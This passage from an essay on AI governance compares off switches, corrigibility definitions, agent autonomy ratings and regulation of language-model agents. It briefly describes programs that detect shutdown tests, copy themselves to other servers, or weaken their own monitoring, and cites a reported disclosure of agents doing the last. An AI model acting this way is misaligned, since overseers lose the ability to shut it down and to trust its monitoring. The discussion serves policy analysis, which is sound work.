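For operators of the machines of the time, a reliable off switch was about as useful as a cooperative disposition, because the machines couldn't interfere with the switch. A reliable switch is also harder to build than it sounds, as the failures of MCAS and the Cruise taxi showed. Corrigibility researchers can learn from the details of these failures, such as whether people could reach the control in time and what happened just after they used it.

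A stop control covers only part of the 2015 definition, which also deals with deception, broken safety measures and the creation of new systems. The definition requires a system to report broken safety measures. The FDA's rules for insulin controllers come closest to this, because the device must record malfunctions and alarms, but the device's engineers specify in advance which events it records. No pre-2020 rule required a machine to report a broken safeguard that its designers hadn't thought of.

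The two ideas also need different tests. A firm can check a kill switch by pressing it and counting the orders that remain. A trading program in 2017 could not detect the test and behave well during it, or copy itself to another server beforehand. If a program does either, the test is weak evidence that the firm can shut it down.

### Automated cars and language-model agents

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate AI systems from 0 to 5 on four scales. Autonomy is the ability to act without outside direction. Efficacy is the power to affect the environment, with more weight on the physical world than on a simulation. Goal complexity covers how many subgoals a system can balance and put in order, and generality is the range of tasks it can do. They rate four systems:

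| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 as a plain chatbot | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools such as a browser | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's automated car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The car matches or beats Claude on every property except generality. Most automated cars in 2019 still had a safety driver, so they would rate lower on autonomy, and language-model agents have become much more capable since Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in 2024. Even so, the table suggests that agents are not new, since automated cars, which regulators had been dealing with since 2011, have most of the properties that people now associate with AI agents.

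An agent's corrigibility depends on how general it is. A car's planner chooses paths and speeds, and none of those choices can edit the program that monitors the car. A language-model agent that writes code may be able to open, change or delete the files that control its own monitoring, using the same tools it needs for its work. In October 2026, ABC News reported OpenAI's disclosure that some of its agents had weakened their own monitoring.

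The ratings also depend on what people connect to a model. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel contrast an AI financial adviser that only recommends trades with one that carries out trades worth millions of dollars, though both could use the same underlying model. They suggest reassessing an agent for each deployment, which seems right. A medical regulator's approval of a locked algorithm is informative because the device will keep doing the same thing, but an assessment of a chatbot is much less informative about the same chatbot with access to a hospital's computers.

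### Old rules for new agents

Rules that cover a use still apply when a different kind of system performs it. Suppose a lender replaces its scorecard with a language-model agent that reads applications, asks for missing payslips, makes the decision and emails the applicant. In the United States, the lender still has to give specific and accurate reasons for a refusal. This could be harder than with a scorecard, because the agent can write a fluent explanation that has little to do with how it reached its decision. In the EU, Article 22 of the GDPR still prohibits the automatic refusal unless an exception applies. If the lender also let the agent set the price or quantity of share orders, the EU's rules on algorithmic trading would apply, including the requirement for kill functionality.

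Rules that apply to a technology can stop applying in the same situation. In April 2026, American bank supervisors excluded agentic AI from their new guidance on models. A bank that switched from a scorecard to an agent could therefore move its lending decisions outside the guidance, even though the agent would be harder to validate. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act would still apply to those decisions.

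Few rules deal with agents as such. Raji and Bashir (2026), in *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, found only one formal framework specifically for agentic AI, which Singapore released in January 2026. They add that data protection laws still apply wherever an AI tool handles personal data. Their review left out cars, drones and military equipment, which include the agents with the longest regulatory record, on the understandable grounds that governing physical devices differs from governing software.

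Use-based rules have two gaps when the system is a general agent. First, many jobs aren't regulated uses. An agent that tidies a company's code doesn't lend, diagnose, drive or trade, so most of the older rules don't apply to it. Second, when a rule does apply, it usually regulates the result. Regulation B requires a lender to give a rejected applicant accurate reasons, but it doesn't require the lender to check whether the agent can alter the records that compliance staff would use to verify those reasons.
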